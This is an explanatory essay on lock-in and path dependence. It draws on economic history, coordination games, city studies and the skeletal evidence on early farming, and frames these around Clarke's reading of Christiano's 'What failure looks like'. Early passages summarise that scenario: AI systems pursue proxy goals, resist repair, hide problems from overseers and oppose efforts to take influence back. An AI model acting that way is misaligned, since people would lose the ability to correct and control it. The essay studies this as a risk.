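# The agricultural revolution, colonisation and climate change as examples of lock-in, and what they suggest about AI

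## What does it mean for a society to be locked in to a bad path?

In September 2020 Sam Clarke, then a summer fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, cited climate change, the agricultural revolution and the British colonisation of New Zealand as precedents for a permanent loss of influence over the future. In the agricultural revolution, people went from hunting, fishing and gathering to living by crops and herds. In New Zealand, Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769 and had lost much of their say over the country by 1872. Farming spread over thousands of years, the colonisation of New Zealand took about a century, and climate change is still under way. But in all three Clarke saw people take steps that made sense to them at the time and end up on a course they could not leave, or could leave only with great sacrifice.

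In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) uses history to examine whether a scenario about artificial intelligence could become permanent. The scenario is from the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, a police force can cut the number of reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that improve the measured result. In this scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures come to rely on AI systems that pursue proxies, measurable targets that stand in for what people want. At first, people notice where a proxy goes wrong and fix it. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, the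 systems already in place work against any large attempt at repair, and people lose the ability to steer their society. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Christiano said little about why nobody would stop this in time, so Clarke tried to explain it. He called his answer a best guess, made after about 70 hours of work and conversations with about ten people, and described the argument from history as "far from decisive evidence". He gave a few paragraphs to each of his three cases, all of which have large scholarly literatures.

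### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert uses railway gauge, the width of the track, as an example in his encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. Over half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson had gained his experience on a group of coal tramways near Newcastle that used this gauge, and he kept it when he built modern railways. Most engineers since have favoured a broader gauge, and nobody could explain the standard width from knowledge of today's trains alone.

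Lock-in is a state or course that has become very hard or impossible to leave. It is a stronger condition than path dependence, which can exist without it. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998), by two economists who doubt most claims of harm in this field, mentions a person who parts his hair on the left on a whim and then does so for life. His original whim explains the parting, but he could change it tomorrow, and there may be nothing wrong with it.

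A path can be slow, expensive or physically impossible to reverse. A factory that keeps an outdated machine because it has already paid for it is only slow to change, since the problem ends when the machine wears out. Changing a railway's gauge is expensive. Track and wheels have to fit each other and rarely wear out together, so a railway that replaces either must match the old gauge, which therefore outlasts the equipment. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and Puffert reports that an estimated bill of $5 billion had kept Spain from converting when he wrote. Other changes can't be reversed at any price. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that extinct turtles will not reappear when circumstances favour a shell again, whereas drivers who gave up large engines can go back to them if they regret it.

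A course that is only slow to reverse is not locked in, but slowness can lead to lock-in. In Clarke's account of climate change, people and institutions were slow to act, and in the meantime physical changes built up that no institution can undo.

Some writers on the very long-term future use the word more strictly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define it by what an observer could predict. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.) A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a real chance. Human extinction is one of their examples. The imagined observer knows far more than anyone alive, as if from watching millions of similar civilisations run their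 course, but still cannot predict the weather. Finnveden and colleagues chose this definition over one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who speaks of aspects of a civilisation's future that are "almost impossible to change", because his requires specifying who is unable to change them.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks this is the best definition available but still finds the word "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests that nobody can get out. One of his central cases is a ruling group that shapes society to its preferences for ever, and that group could change its mind at any time but never does. Defining lock-in as persistence does not work well either, since a society might be stuck in a cycle of boom and bust in which nothing stays the same for long. The definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoids both problems,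 but it is unclear how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall in it is "significant". Because this makes lock-in a matter of degree, MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" instead. He means effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. He is responding to people who think that, short of extinction, the effects of anything done today will eventually disappear.

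None of Clarke's three cases can meet that standard yet. Even farming, the oldest, has a short history compared with the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind. We can learn from history that people were unable to leave a path for generations or even millennia, but not that they will never leave it.

Persistence is also not bad in itself. *What is lock-in?*, a post from the organisation Formation Research, defines lock-in as a feature of the world staying stable for a long time, a definition that includes the pyramids of Giza. Calling a lock-in harmful requires a further judgement about how it affects the people who live with it. The post also distinguishes accidental from deliberate lock-in. This distinction matters for Clarke's list, because nobody set out to warm the climate, while the British in New Zealand set out to acquire land.

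### Clarke's five mechanisms

Clarke uses "lock-in" in roughly its everyday sense, to mean that humanity gets stuck on a course worse than others it could have taken. He describes five mechanisms that can cause this.

He begins with *short-term incentives and collective action*. Suppose the shopkeepers in a street would all prefer to close on Sundays, but any shop that closes alone loses customers to the rest, so all of them open. This is a collective action problem: each actor gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off when all make it. In a coordination problem, too, everyone would gain by switching together but nobody gains by switching alone. The difference is that once everyone has switched, each has good reason to stay with the new choice. Puffert describes farms that could control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals, a method that often fails if spray drifts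 in from the neighbours' fields. If all the farms in a district agreed to switch, the agreement would largely hold by itself. An agreement among the shopkeepers would need enforcement, because a shop has good reason to open when its neighbours are all closed.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when those who profit from an activity gain influence over the bodies meant to restrain it. A small-scale example is taxi owners funding the election campaigns of the councillors who set the number of taxi licences. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which he says spent $17 million lobbying the US government when regulators were trying to bring in new rules in 2019.

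Under *genuine ambiguity*, people disagree in good faith about whether the course is bad. Suppose a school drills its pupils for exams and their results improve. A parent who suspects that the children are learning less has no figure to support that view. Clarke thinks that measurable success generally has this advantage in arguments. His own example is capitalism, where people can reasonably disagree about whether growth will produce the technology to make up for its side effects before those become catastrophic. People who disagree about how serious a shared problem is will find it harder to act on it together.

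*Dependency and deskilling* can happen to a driver who follows a navigation device for years. She arranges her journeys around the device and loses the skill it replaced, so she can no longer cross her own city without it. To illustrate dependency across a whole society, Clarke imagines research showing that using electricity will eventually make the future worse than it could have been. He expects that people would look for ways to modify the grid and that some would try to undermine the research, but that they would not give up electricity, since doing so would at the least badly destabilise society.

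The last mechanism is *opposition to taking influence back*. Suppose a family hires a manager to run its firm. When the family tries to dismiss him, it finds that he prepares the accounts it uses to judge him, and that the staff and suppliers answer to him. He can hide problems from the family or openly fight the dismissal, and Clarke describes both forms of opposition. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems are in the manager's position, whereas in the historical cases any such opposition comes from people.

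Clarke does not find all five in any one case. The table gives his claims in brief, and they are not settled history.

| Mechanism | Climate change | Agricultural revolution | Colonisation of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | A power company that gives up fossil fuels alone loses to its competitors | Farming groups outnumbered foragers and displaced them | Each tribe gained by trading land for guns and tools |
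| Regulatory capture | Oil companies lobbied to weaken EU climate law | – | – |
| Genuine ambiguity | Scientists reached no consensus until the 1990s, and some people still deny the problem | – | Trade at first made Māori better off |
| Dependency and deskilling | – | Foraging could not feed the larger population, and people had probably lost some of the skills | – |
| Opposition to taking influence back | – | – | The British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars |

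Short-term incentives are the only mechanism that appears in every case. This is a problem for the comparison, because Clarke relies on dependency and opposition to explain why a bad course might never end. Incentives, capture and ambiguity mostly explain why people let it continue. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, weighted the mechanisms in the same way. Yet dependency and opposition each appear in only one case, and neither appears in climate change. Clarke acknowledges this, attributing the irreversible damage to the physics of the climate system and only the delay to human institutions.

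The blanks are debatable too. Clarke could have entered dependency under climate change as well, because his example of dependency is electricity, and he notes that most generating companies make it from fossil fuels.

### Four questions for each case

Liebowitz and Margolis tell a story about which side of the road people drive on. Almost everyone would rather drive on the right, but one early driver swerves left, perhaps to avoid a puddle. The next driver sees him and keeps left for safety, others copy them both, and eventually the whole country drives on the side most people like less. This could happen, but Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on path dependence too often stop at showing that such a thing is possible, without asking whether it did happen. Readers can ask four questions about any supposed case.

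Liebowitz and Margolis count a bad outcome as a failure only if it was remediable, meaning that people passed up a feasible arrangement whose benefits would have exceeded its costs. If nobody could have known better, or if switching would cost more than it is worth, they call the outcome regrettable but not inefficient. Puffert finds this test useful for judging policy but too narrow for explaining history, because people so often choose without knowing where the choice leads. He cites the undersized coal wagons that British railways kept until the mid-twentieth century. The historian Scott estimated that replacing them and the equipment around them would have saved about 56 percent of railway operating costs. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation protected the owners, and the wagons were replaced only after the state had nationalised both railways and mines. A single railway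 company had no better path available, but Parliament may have had one, because it could change the rules. Scott did not work out whether the change would have repaid its cost.

How long a society stayed on a path proves little by itself, because people may have kept to a practice that suited them all along. We also need to know what reinforced the path. Puffert (2024), in a handbook chapter also titled *Path Dependence*, says people can be held to a course by equipment that has to fit other equipment, investments that nobody can recover, the difficulty of getting many parties to move at once, and increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Clarke's mechanisms add politics and force. The best evidence for any of these would be a record of people who wanted to leave the path, or tried to, and of what stopped them.

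Judging a path to be bad requires saying for whom it is worse and compared with what. Clarke claims that farming arguably made human life worse on average for thousands of years, though he notes that specialists dispute part of the skeletal evidence. An average would hide what happened in New Zealand, where the settlers gained much of what Māori lost. The verdict can also depend on the choice of comparison. Clarke had offered predictive policing software, which he describes as biased against people of colour, as an example of harmful short-term incentives. Shah asked whether people who could weigh the long-term effects would reject a biased algorithm if the alternative were more crime, higher costs and the biases of human officers. Clarke granted the point, and added that one would also have to consider the chance of the algorithm becoming entrenched.

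We can test an apparent lock-in by checking whether anyone has reversed it. If some people left the same path, leaving was possible, and it would be useful to learn what they had to give up and why others stayed. Clarke chose cases in which the mechanisms had taken full effect. He listed finding counterexamples as future work, and without them nobody can say how often a society that starts down a bad path leaves it.

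## Why can a poor early choice become hard to reverse?

People can end up stuck with a poor option even when each of them chose sensibly and nobody forced them. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a small mathematical model of how this happens. He described it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and in a 1989 journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, the idea went so far against the economics of its day that publication took six years and 14 rewrites.

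### A lead that nobody can overtake

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one at a time, when their old machine wears out, and must keep what they choose. Half, the R-types, prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Both technologies also have increasing returns, because experience with each one leads to better versions of it.

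In Puffert's numerical version, before anyone has adopted either technology, an R-type gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, while an S-type gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its payoff, so A makes up its 2-point disadvantage for S-types once it is 20 adopters ahead. Beyond that lead, S-types choose A too. R-types were already choosing it, so every newcomer now adopts A and its lead keeps growing.

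*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a paper on computer simulation, derives the general rule. Let nA and nB be the numbers who have adopted each technology, aS and bS what an S-type gets from A and B at the start, and s what each earlier adopter adds for an S-type. S-types go over to A when

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

which in Puffert's version is 2 / 0.1 = 20. A matching condition tells when R-types go over to B.

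The order of arrival decides which technology wins. Arthur treats it as random, with the next person equally likely to be an R-type or an S-type. Until one technology leads by 20, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one. One of them is certain to reach that lead eventually. This takes 400 arrivals on average, and A and B are equally likely to get there first. An observer who knew everyone's tastes and every payoff could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

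Lock-in depends on returns continuing to rise as more people adopt a technology. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites, and Arthur expects technologies like this to share a market, because new adopters choose whichever has fallen behind. He also notes that two technologies with increasing returns may both survive if people reach a point where they have nothing more to learn from further use. Where returns keep rising, a small subsidy can change the outcome only early on, because the gap it has to close grows with each new adopter.

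Nobody has made a mistake yet in this case of lock-in. If A wins, the R-types are pleased and the S-types are not. Arthur then shows that everyone can lose by giving all the newcomers the same tastes. If we shorten the steps in his example from ten adopters to one, A is worth 10 + n to a new adopter and B is worth 4 + 3n, where n is the number of earlier adopters of that option.

| Earlier adopters of the option (n) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
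|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays the next adopter | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| B pays the next adopter | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 31 |

The first newcomer would get 10 from A and 4 from B, and so takes A. The second would get 11 from A but still only 4 from B, which has no adopters, and for the tenth the choice is between 19 and 4. Nobody picks B, although it would give more than A if each had more than three adopters. Ten people who all take A get 145 between them, whereas ten who all took B would get 175. But B's total overtakes A's only after the seventh adopter, and the first three would have to accept less than they would get from A so that later adopters could benefit.

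Liebowitz and Margolis, the two sceptics about harmful lock-in, criticise this example in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They argue that if newcomers know the table, they can see that they would do better to wait, so it is unclear why anyone goes first. They also argue that if somebody owns B, the owner can profit by getting people to start with it. In the example, the owner could pay the first adopter 6 and the second 3, which brings each of them up to the 10 they would get from A. The third needs no payment. The owner could then recover this money by charging the fourth adopter 3 and the fifth 6, and would make a profit on everyone after that. Liebowitz and Margolis compare this to a landowner who offers low rents to the first firms in a new district and recovers the money when the district fills up.

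Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that nobody owns the technologies or sets their price. Puffert thinks the assumption fits railway gauge well, because nobody owned the gauges and the builders of early local lines did not foresee a connected network. It also fits Clarke's cases, at least in part. Nobody could offer foraging or a stable climate at a discount, because neither has an owner.

### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

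The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop the typebars from jamming, and how mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had hardly more than 5,000 of these machines. Rival makers soon had designs that did not need the layout, and some of these designs used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

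Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners studied the layout that offices had. Typists could not easily change their habits, so the main makers of rival machines, who could change their keys cheaply, began offering QWERTY between 1895 and 1905. David names three conditions that kept the layout in use: typists' skills have to match the keyboard, each new user makes the system cheaper for the rest, and nobody can get back the time spent learning.

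David also claimed that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard, a layout patented in 1932, repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed that claim in *The Fable of the Keys*. As Puffert recounts, they showed that the dramatic figures for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, put it at about 10 percent. Puffert accepts their conclusion that retraining would cost more than it is worth. But he points out that they never addressed the typing schools, which David used to explain how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but gave no evidence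 that any did so in the years that mattered.

Later research has not settled on one side. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) used probability theory and simple search experiments to test stories about the layout's origin, and found strong support for David's and Arthur's view that it was path dependent. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) found that QWERTY and its national variants met users' needs and solved the technical problems of their day very efficiently. These findings are compatible, since a layout can suit the machines of 1873, survive because of the order of events, and be somewhat slower than the best alternative today. QWERTY is therefore decent evidence of path dependence, but weak evidence of a harmful lock-in.

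The dispute led Liebowitz and Margolis to separate three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrate with the contest between two video cassette formats, VHS and Beta. If the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, that is first-degree path dependence, and nobody has lost anything. If Beta later proved better, but nobody could have known this when the choice was made, that is second-degree path dependence. In third-degree path dependence, the outcome was remediable because someone knew, or could have found out, that Beta was better, and there was a feasible way to get it, but people ended up with VHS anyway. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote that nobody had yet documented a convincing case of third-degree path dependence.

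The real contest supports them on one point, that an early lead can be overcome. Sony had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years with its Betamax recorder, whose first cassettes held one hour. In 1977 a VHS machine that could record for four hours went on sale, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Beta lost its lead because buyers cared about recording time and few people yet owned a recorder of either kind. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the same question in a laboratory by having volunteers choose between competing products over time. They found no case in which people stayed with the inferior one, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But the volunteers had no years of practice to unlearn and no factory to write off, which are the obstacles David had in mind.

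The demand for proof that a better option was known is hard to meet where people can only learn how good something is by using it. Puffert cites Robin Cowan's study of nuclear reactors. The dominant light-water design came from submarines, and governments rushed it into power stations during the Cold War to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology. Engineers then gained experience with that design and very little with the others, some of which might have turned out better with equal development. Research into clean and dirty energy can become uneven in the same way. Nobody could have shown at the time that another reactor was superior, so the case fails the third-degree test. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that a claim about what engineers would have learned on another path can be neither proved nor refuted. That is true, but it leaves open whether the chosen path was the best one.

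### When an agreement is enough

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people could know of a better standard but stay with a worse one because everyone else uses it. That would be a coordination problem, like the one Puffert's farmers face with insects and sprays. In the table below, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your neighbour's.

| | Neighbour uses insects | Neighbour sprays |
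|---|---|---|
| **You use insects** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **You spray** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

When both farmers spray, a farmer who stops alone gets 0 instead of 3. If they agree to stop together, each gets 5. A farmer who then sprayed again would get only 3, so neither has a reason to break the agreement.

The farmers do need to trust each other, though. Using insects yields 5 if the neighbour keeps his word and 0 if he does not, while spraying yields a safe 3, so using insects is better only if the chance that he keeps his word is above 60 percent. Now suppose that ten neighbours all have to switch and that each is 95 percent reliable, independently of the others. The chance that all ten switch is just under 60 percent, so it is better to keep spraying. This is why large groups can stay with a standard that every member dislikes, and why it helps if a government sets a single date for everyone to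 switch, as Sweden did when it changed the side of the road people drive on.

The shopkeepers who would all prefer to close on Sundays have a collective action problem, and their payoffs look different.

| | Other shop closes | Other shop opens |
|---|---|---|
| **You close** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **You open** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each shop earns 1 more by opening, whatever the other does. Both therefore open and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by staying closed. Perfect trust would solve the farmers' problem, but it doesn't help here, because a shop that trusts the other to stay closed still earns more by opening.

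A penalty does help. With a fine of 2 for opening on a Sunday, each shop does better by closing, whatever the other does. Opening now earns it 3 when the other is closed, compared with 4 for closing, and 0 when the other is open, compared with 1 for closing. Two shops that face each other every week may manage without a fine, since a shop that opened would gain 1 on the first Sunday and lose 2 on every Sunday after that. With hundreds of shops, it is harder to see who cheated and harder to punish them. Someone also has to pay for the inspectors, and each shop would rather the others did.

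Real cases often involve both problems. A country may need to agree with others on a common technical standard and also to stop them from free-riding on its efforts. An agreement can settle the standard and still fail to prevent free-riding.

### Power and rivalry between groups

In these examples the people are roughly equal and would all gain from the better outcome. Many social arrangements favour some people over others, and those who benefit may be able to preserve them. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is more prone to path dependence than markets. A firm with a bad product may lose its customers to a competitor, but a country has one tax code at a time and its residents cannot switch to another. Politicians often think no further than the next election. Those in office can also change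 the rules to make themselves harder to remove, so that a small early advantage grows.

James Mahoney, a sociologist, described the same process in *Path Dependence in Historical Sociology* (2000). He listed four reasons why an institution may persist: people think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, it serves a function in a larger system, people believe it is right, or a powerful group supports it. A powerful group can preserve an institution even when most people would prefer to change it. Suppose that only landowners may vote. They pass laws that help them acquire more land, which makes them richer, and they use their wealth to defeat proposals to let more people vote. They would oppose these proposals even if shown that a wider franchise would benefit the country as a whole, because they themselves would lose by it. According to Mahoney, such an arrangement ends when the group that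 supports it weakens or its opponents grow stronger.

The argument that people will pay to correct a costly mistake may not hold when some people benefit from the mistake. Those it harms may have no money to offer, and those who benefit may not believe a promise of compensation from people who are about to gain power over them. Liebowitz and Margolis cite the economist Oliver Williamson's related point that people may deliberately make a redistributive arrangement hard to change, to bind the parties to a political bargain. They treat this rigidity as an unavoidable drawback of the bargain, which is reasonable if all sides agreed to the arrangement, but not if one side imposed it.

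Institutions depend on what people expect of each other. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that shared experience gives people matching expectations, which let them act together without anyone in charge. He also compares an organisation's internal codes and channels of communication to long-lasting equipment. For example, if an office abolishes its filing system, its staff can no longer use what they learned about finding things in it.

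Competition between groups can entrench a practice even if nobody chooses it for its benefits. For example, one of two groups of 1,000 people might adopt a custom that makes life slightly harder but lets its population grow by 0.5 percent a year, while the other group stays the same size. After 500 years the first group would have about 12,000 people. If the two quarrelled over land, the larger group would probably win, and the custom would spread with it. Its members might all agree that life was better before, but if they gave up the custom they would risk being outnumbered, and an agreement among themselves would not bind their rivals. This is a collective action problem between groups, and there is usually no authority above them to impose penalties.

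### Portage towns and bombed cities

Economists have looked for evidence of this in the location of cities. People move to a city partly because other people already live there, which is a form of increasing returns, so a city might stay where it is long after the site has lost its original advantage. Its location might also reflect natural features that still matter, such as a harbour or a fertile plain. Two well-known studies reached different conclusions.

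In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied American sites where rapids or falls interrupted a river. Boats had to stop there, and people carried the goods around the obstacle, a practice called portage. Traders settled at these sites, and some of the falls also powered early mills. Many of the sites lie on the fall line, where the rivers of the south-east drop to the coastal plain, and Richmond, Virginia, grew up at one of them. Canals and railways later removed the need for portage, and steam and electricity replaced the water wheel.

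Bleakley and Lin used census figures and satellite images of lights at night to compare the portage sites with other places along the same rivers and with stretches of the fall line that no major river crosses. In 2000 the areas around the old portage sites were still roughly two to three times as densely populated as comparable places nearby. The difference lasted through the twentieth century, but it should have shrunk as old buildings wore out if those buildings were all that kept people there. Bleakley and Lin conclude that the location of these cities is path dependent. Researchers have run similar tests using colonial railways in Africa.

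The location of the falls, rather than chance, largely determined where the portage towns began. The study shows that a geographical advantage can continue to influence where cities are after it has lost its value. It does not show that the cities are in bad places, because nobody knows how much better off Virginia would be with its capital somewhere else.

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein examined whether a huge shock could permanently change the relative sizes of cities. They studied the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which hit 66 cities and destroyed almost half of the buildings in them. Some cities lost as much as half of their population as people died or fled. If early luck decides which cities are large, some of the badly hit cities should never have regained their rank.

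Davis and Weinstein measured how much wartime bombing had shrunk each of 114 Japanese cities between 1940 and 1947, relative to the others, and compared this with each city's growth from 1947 to 1960. If the bombing had permanently changed the cities' relative sizes, a city's losses would not predict its later growth. If the cities had recovered completely, each would have regained what it lost, and the estimates were close to this. A typical city was back at its former relative size within about 15 years of the war, and even Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually returned to their earlier growth trends. Davis and Weinstein concluded that lasting features of geography largely determine where people concentrate, though increasing returns may affect how strongly they do so.

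The Japanese result counts against the idea that a temporary shock can easily send cities down a new path, but it is weaker evidence against lock-in. The bombs destroyed houses and factories, but property rights, the routes of roads and railways, and family ties largely survived, and people had good reason to expect others to return to Osaka. If they came back because of that expectation, they were coordinating on the old pattern, which is consistent with lock-in. The American study is a better test of whether geography alone keeps cities in place, because the cities it examined stayed after their natural advantage lost its value. Japan's harbours and plains were as useful in 1960 as before the war, so the recovery doesn't show whether people returned for the geography or because they expected others to return.

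## Did farming make people's lives worse?

Clarke counts the agricultural revolution among his bad paths because farming arguably made human life worse on average for thousands of years. If it didn't, people would have had little reason to go back to foraging, even if they were unable to. Archaeologists and anthropologists have argued since the 1960s about whether farming made life worse, using skeletons, ancient DNA and studies of people who still live partly by foraging.

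Farming began separately in at least a dozen places across Asia, Africa, New Guinea and the Americas, according to *Bioarchaeology of Neolithic Çatalhöyük Reveals Fundamental Transitions in Health, Mobility, and Lifestyle* (Larsen, Knüsel and colleagues, 2019). The oldest is the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) dates the first larger, permanent settlements there, which made heavy use of stored grain, to about 11,000 years ago. People in the region still hunted and gathered a good deal two thousand years later. In China, people domesticated millet between about 10,300 and 8,700 years ago, and rice some 2,000 years after that. Farming reached southern Europe about 8,000 years ago, but became widespread around the Baltic only about 4,000 years ago.

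In the Levant and China, the change to farming took far longer than a lifetime. In parts of Europe it could be abrupt, because farmers moved in from elsewhere.

### The case against farming

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society". He thought they had plenty of leisure because they had no commercial markets to tempt them into working more. In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos edited *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, which compared the skeletons of foragers and early farmers in many parts of the world. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021) summarises this early work as showing that adults generally became shorter after the transition to farming and their bones had more signs of disease.

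Jared Diamond brought the argument to a wide public in 1987 with his essay *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. He argued that foragers ate a varied diet, while farmers relied on a few starchy crops and could starve when one of them failed. Farmers also lived close together, which helped parasites and infections spread. He also blamed farming for class divisions and inequality between the sexes.

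### What bones and DNA can show

A child who is seriously ill or badly fed may temporarily stop forming tooth enamel, which leaves a permanent groove in the tooth. Small holes in the eye sockets or the top of the skull can be a sign of anaemia, but infection and malnutrition can also produce them. New bone on the surface of the shin usually results from a local infection. Researchers can't identify a particular disease from any of these marks. They also use adult height, because hunger and illness in childhood can stunt growth.

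Height is the measure with the most data. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses from several continents, though in some places people stayed the same height or grew taller. But average height would also drop, without anyone becoming less healthy, if shorter people replaced taller ones. Genes account for about 80 percent of the variation in height within many modern populations, and migrants brought farming to much of Europe. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) found that Europe's foragers had more of the gene variants that make people tall than its first farmers did.

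Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two explanations. They studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago and for whom they had both DNA and an estimate of height from the bones. They predicted each person's height from the DNA by adding up the small effects that many gene variants have on height in people today, then compared the prediction with the height estimated from the bones. Relative to the foragers before them, people of the Neolithic, the period of Europe's first farmers, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than their DNA predicted. The shortfall shrank in each later period.

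This suggests that early farmers had harder childhoods, but the evidence is weak. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would still turn up by chance about 4 times in 100. When Marciniak and colleagues also allowed for ancestry, the gap fell to 2.82 cm, which would turn up by chance 12 times in 100. A 2021 preprint of the study covered 160 people, only 24 of them from before farming. Its genetic scores explained about 4 percent of the variation in height, too little to remove much of the genetic difference between two populations.

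Stock and colleagues used a much larger sample, but without individual DNA. They estimated the heights of 3,507 people from 366 sites in seven regions, and arranged them by date instead of sorting them into foragers and farmers. In most regions, people had become smaller before farming arrived. In the Levant, men became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, starting long before anyone farmed. Their height then held steady for some 6,000 years. Height in China changed little until about 3,000 years ago. In South Asia, both sexes became shorter throughout the last 10,000 years. In Central Europe, they became taller between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, as farming spread there.

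Stock and colleagues suggest that milk may explain the increase in height in Europe, since people there were evolving the ability to digest it as adults at around the same time. They call the evidence for this provisional, and migration by taller people could have had the same effect. Migration could also hide a real decline in health elsewhere. Still, heights didn't drop in several regions when farming arrived, as they should have if it stunted people wherever they took it up.

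### Life in an early farming town

Çatalhöyük, in south-central Turkey, shows in more detail the hardships early farmers faced. People lived there from about 7100 to 5950 BCE, growing mostly wheat and keeping sheep and goats. At the town's peak, 3,500 to 8,000 people lived in tightly packed houses close to animal pens, latrines and refuse. Larsen and colleagues studied the complete skeletons of 470 people and partial remains of 272 more, many of them from graves under the house floors. Soil from the site contained parasite eggs.

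Almost everyone had grooves in their enamel, and tooth decay was common, as it usually is where people eat a lot of cereal. Of 93 skulls, 25 had healed dents from blows with hard, round objects, perhaps clay balls thrown with slings. Twelve of those 25 people had recovered from more than one blow. Over time, leg bones became stronger in ways that suggest people walked farther and worked harder, probably because they had to take their herds farther from town.

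Other evidence is less bleak. Children grew at about the same rate as well-nourished children today, and the skeletons show no signs of tuberculosis or leprosy, which spread in dense populations. Signs of infection on the bones fell from 33 percent in the early period to 26 percent when the town was most crowded and 19 percent after it had shrunk. If crowding alone had determined infection, the rate would have been highest in the middle period. *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* (2021) compared the depth of the enamel grooves across populations and found them less severe at Çatalhöyük than among European foragers of the last ice age. The people of Çatalhöyük lived in dirty surroundings and did heavy work, but there is little sign that they were chronically starving. Because the town's first residents were already farmers, changes during its history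 can't show how its people compared with the foragers who came before.

### The osteological paradox

In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues argued that a healthier population can leave behind sicker-looking skeletons. They called this the osteological paradox. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate it began.

Bone takes time to react to disease. A child who dies within days of falling ill leaves a skeleton that looks normal, so a lesion shows that the person survived for at least a while. Suppose 100 children in each of two villages catch the same serious infection, and every survivor develops a lesion.

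| | Village with poor care | Village with good care |
|---|---|---|
| Children who fall ill | 100 | 100 |
| Die before their bones react | 60 | 20 |
| Survive, with a lesion | 40 | 80 |

Everyone is eventually buried in their village's cemetery. An archaeologist who digs up the cemeteries will find lesions on 40 percent of the skeletons from the first village and 80 percent from the second. She might easily conclude that the second village was less healthy.

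The dead are also an unrepresentative sample of the living. At any age, some people are frailer than others, meaning more likely to die. Children who died at ten were therefore sicker, on the whole, than ten-year-olds who survived. Nobody can observe how much sicker, and the difference may vary between societies.

Population growth can also make it look as though people had begun to die younger when they hadn't. A village with a high birth rate has many children and so buries many of them, even if each child is as likely to survive as before. This lowers the average age of the skeletons. Early farming populations often grew, so young skeletons in their cemeteries are poor evidence of shorter lives.

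So more lesions among farmers might mean either that more of them fell ill or that more of the sick recovered. Height is ambiguous in a similar way, because stored grain might have kept alive some undernourished children who would have died in a foraging band, and who then grew into short adults.

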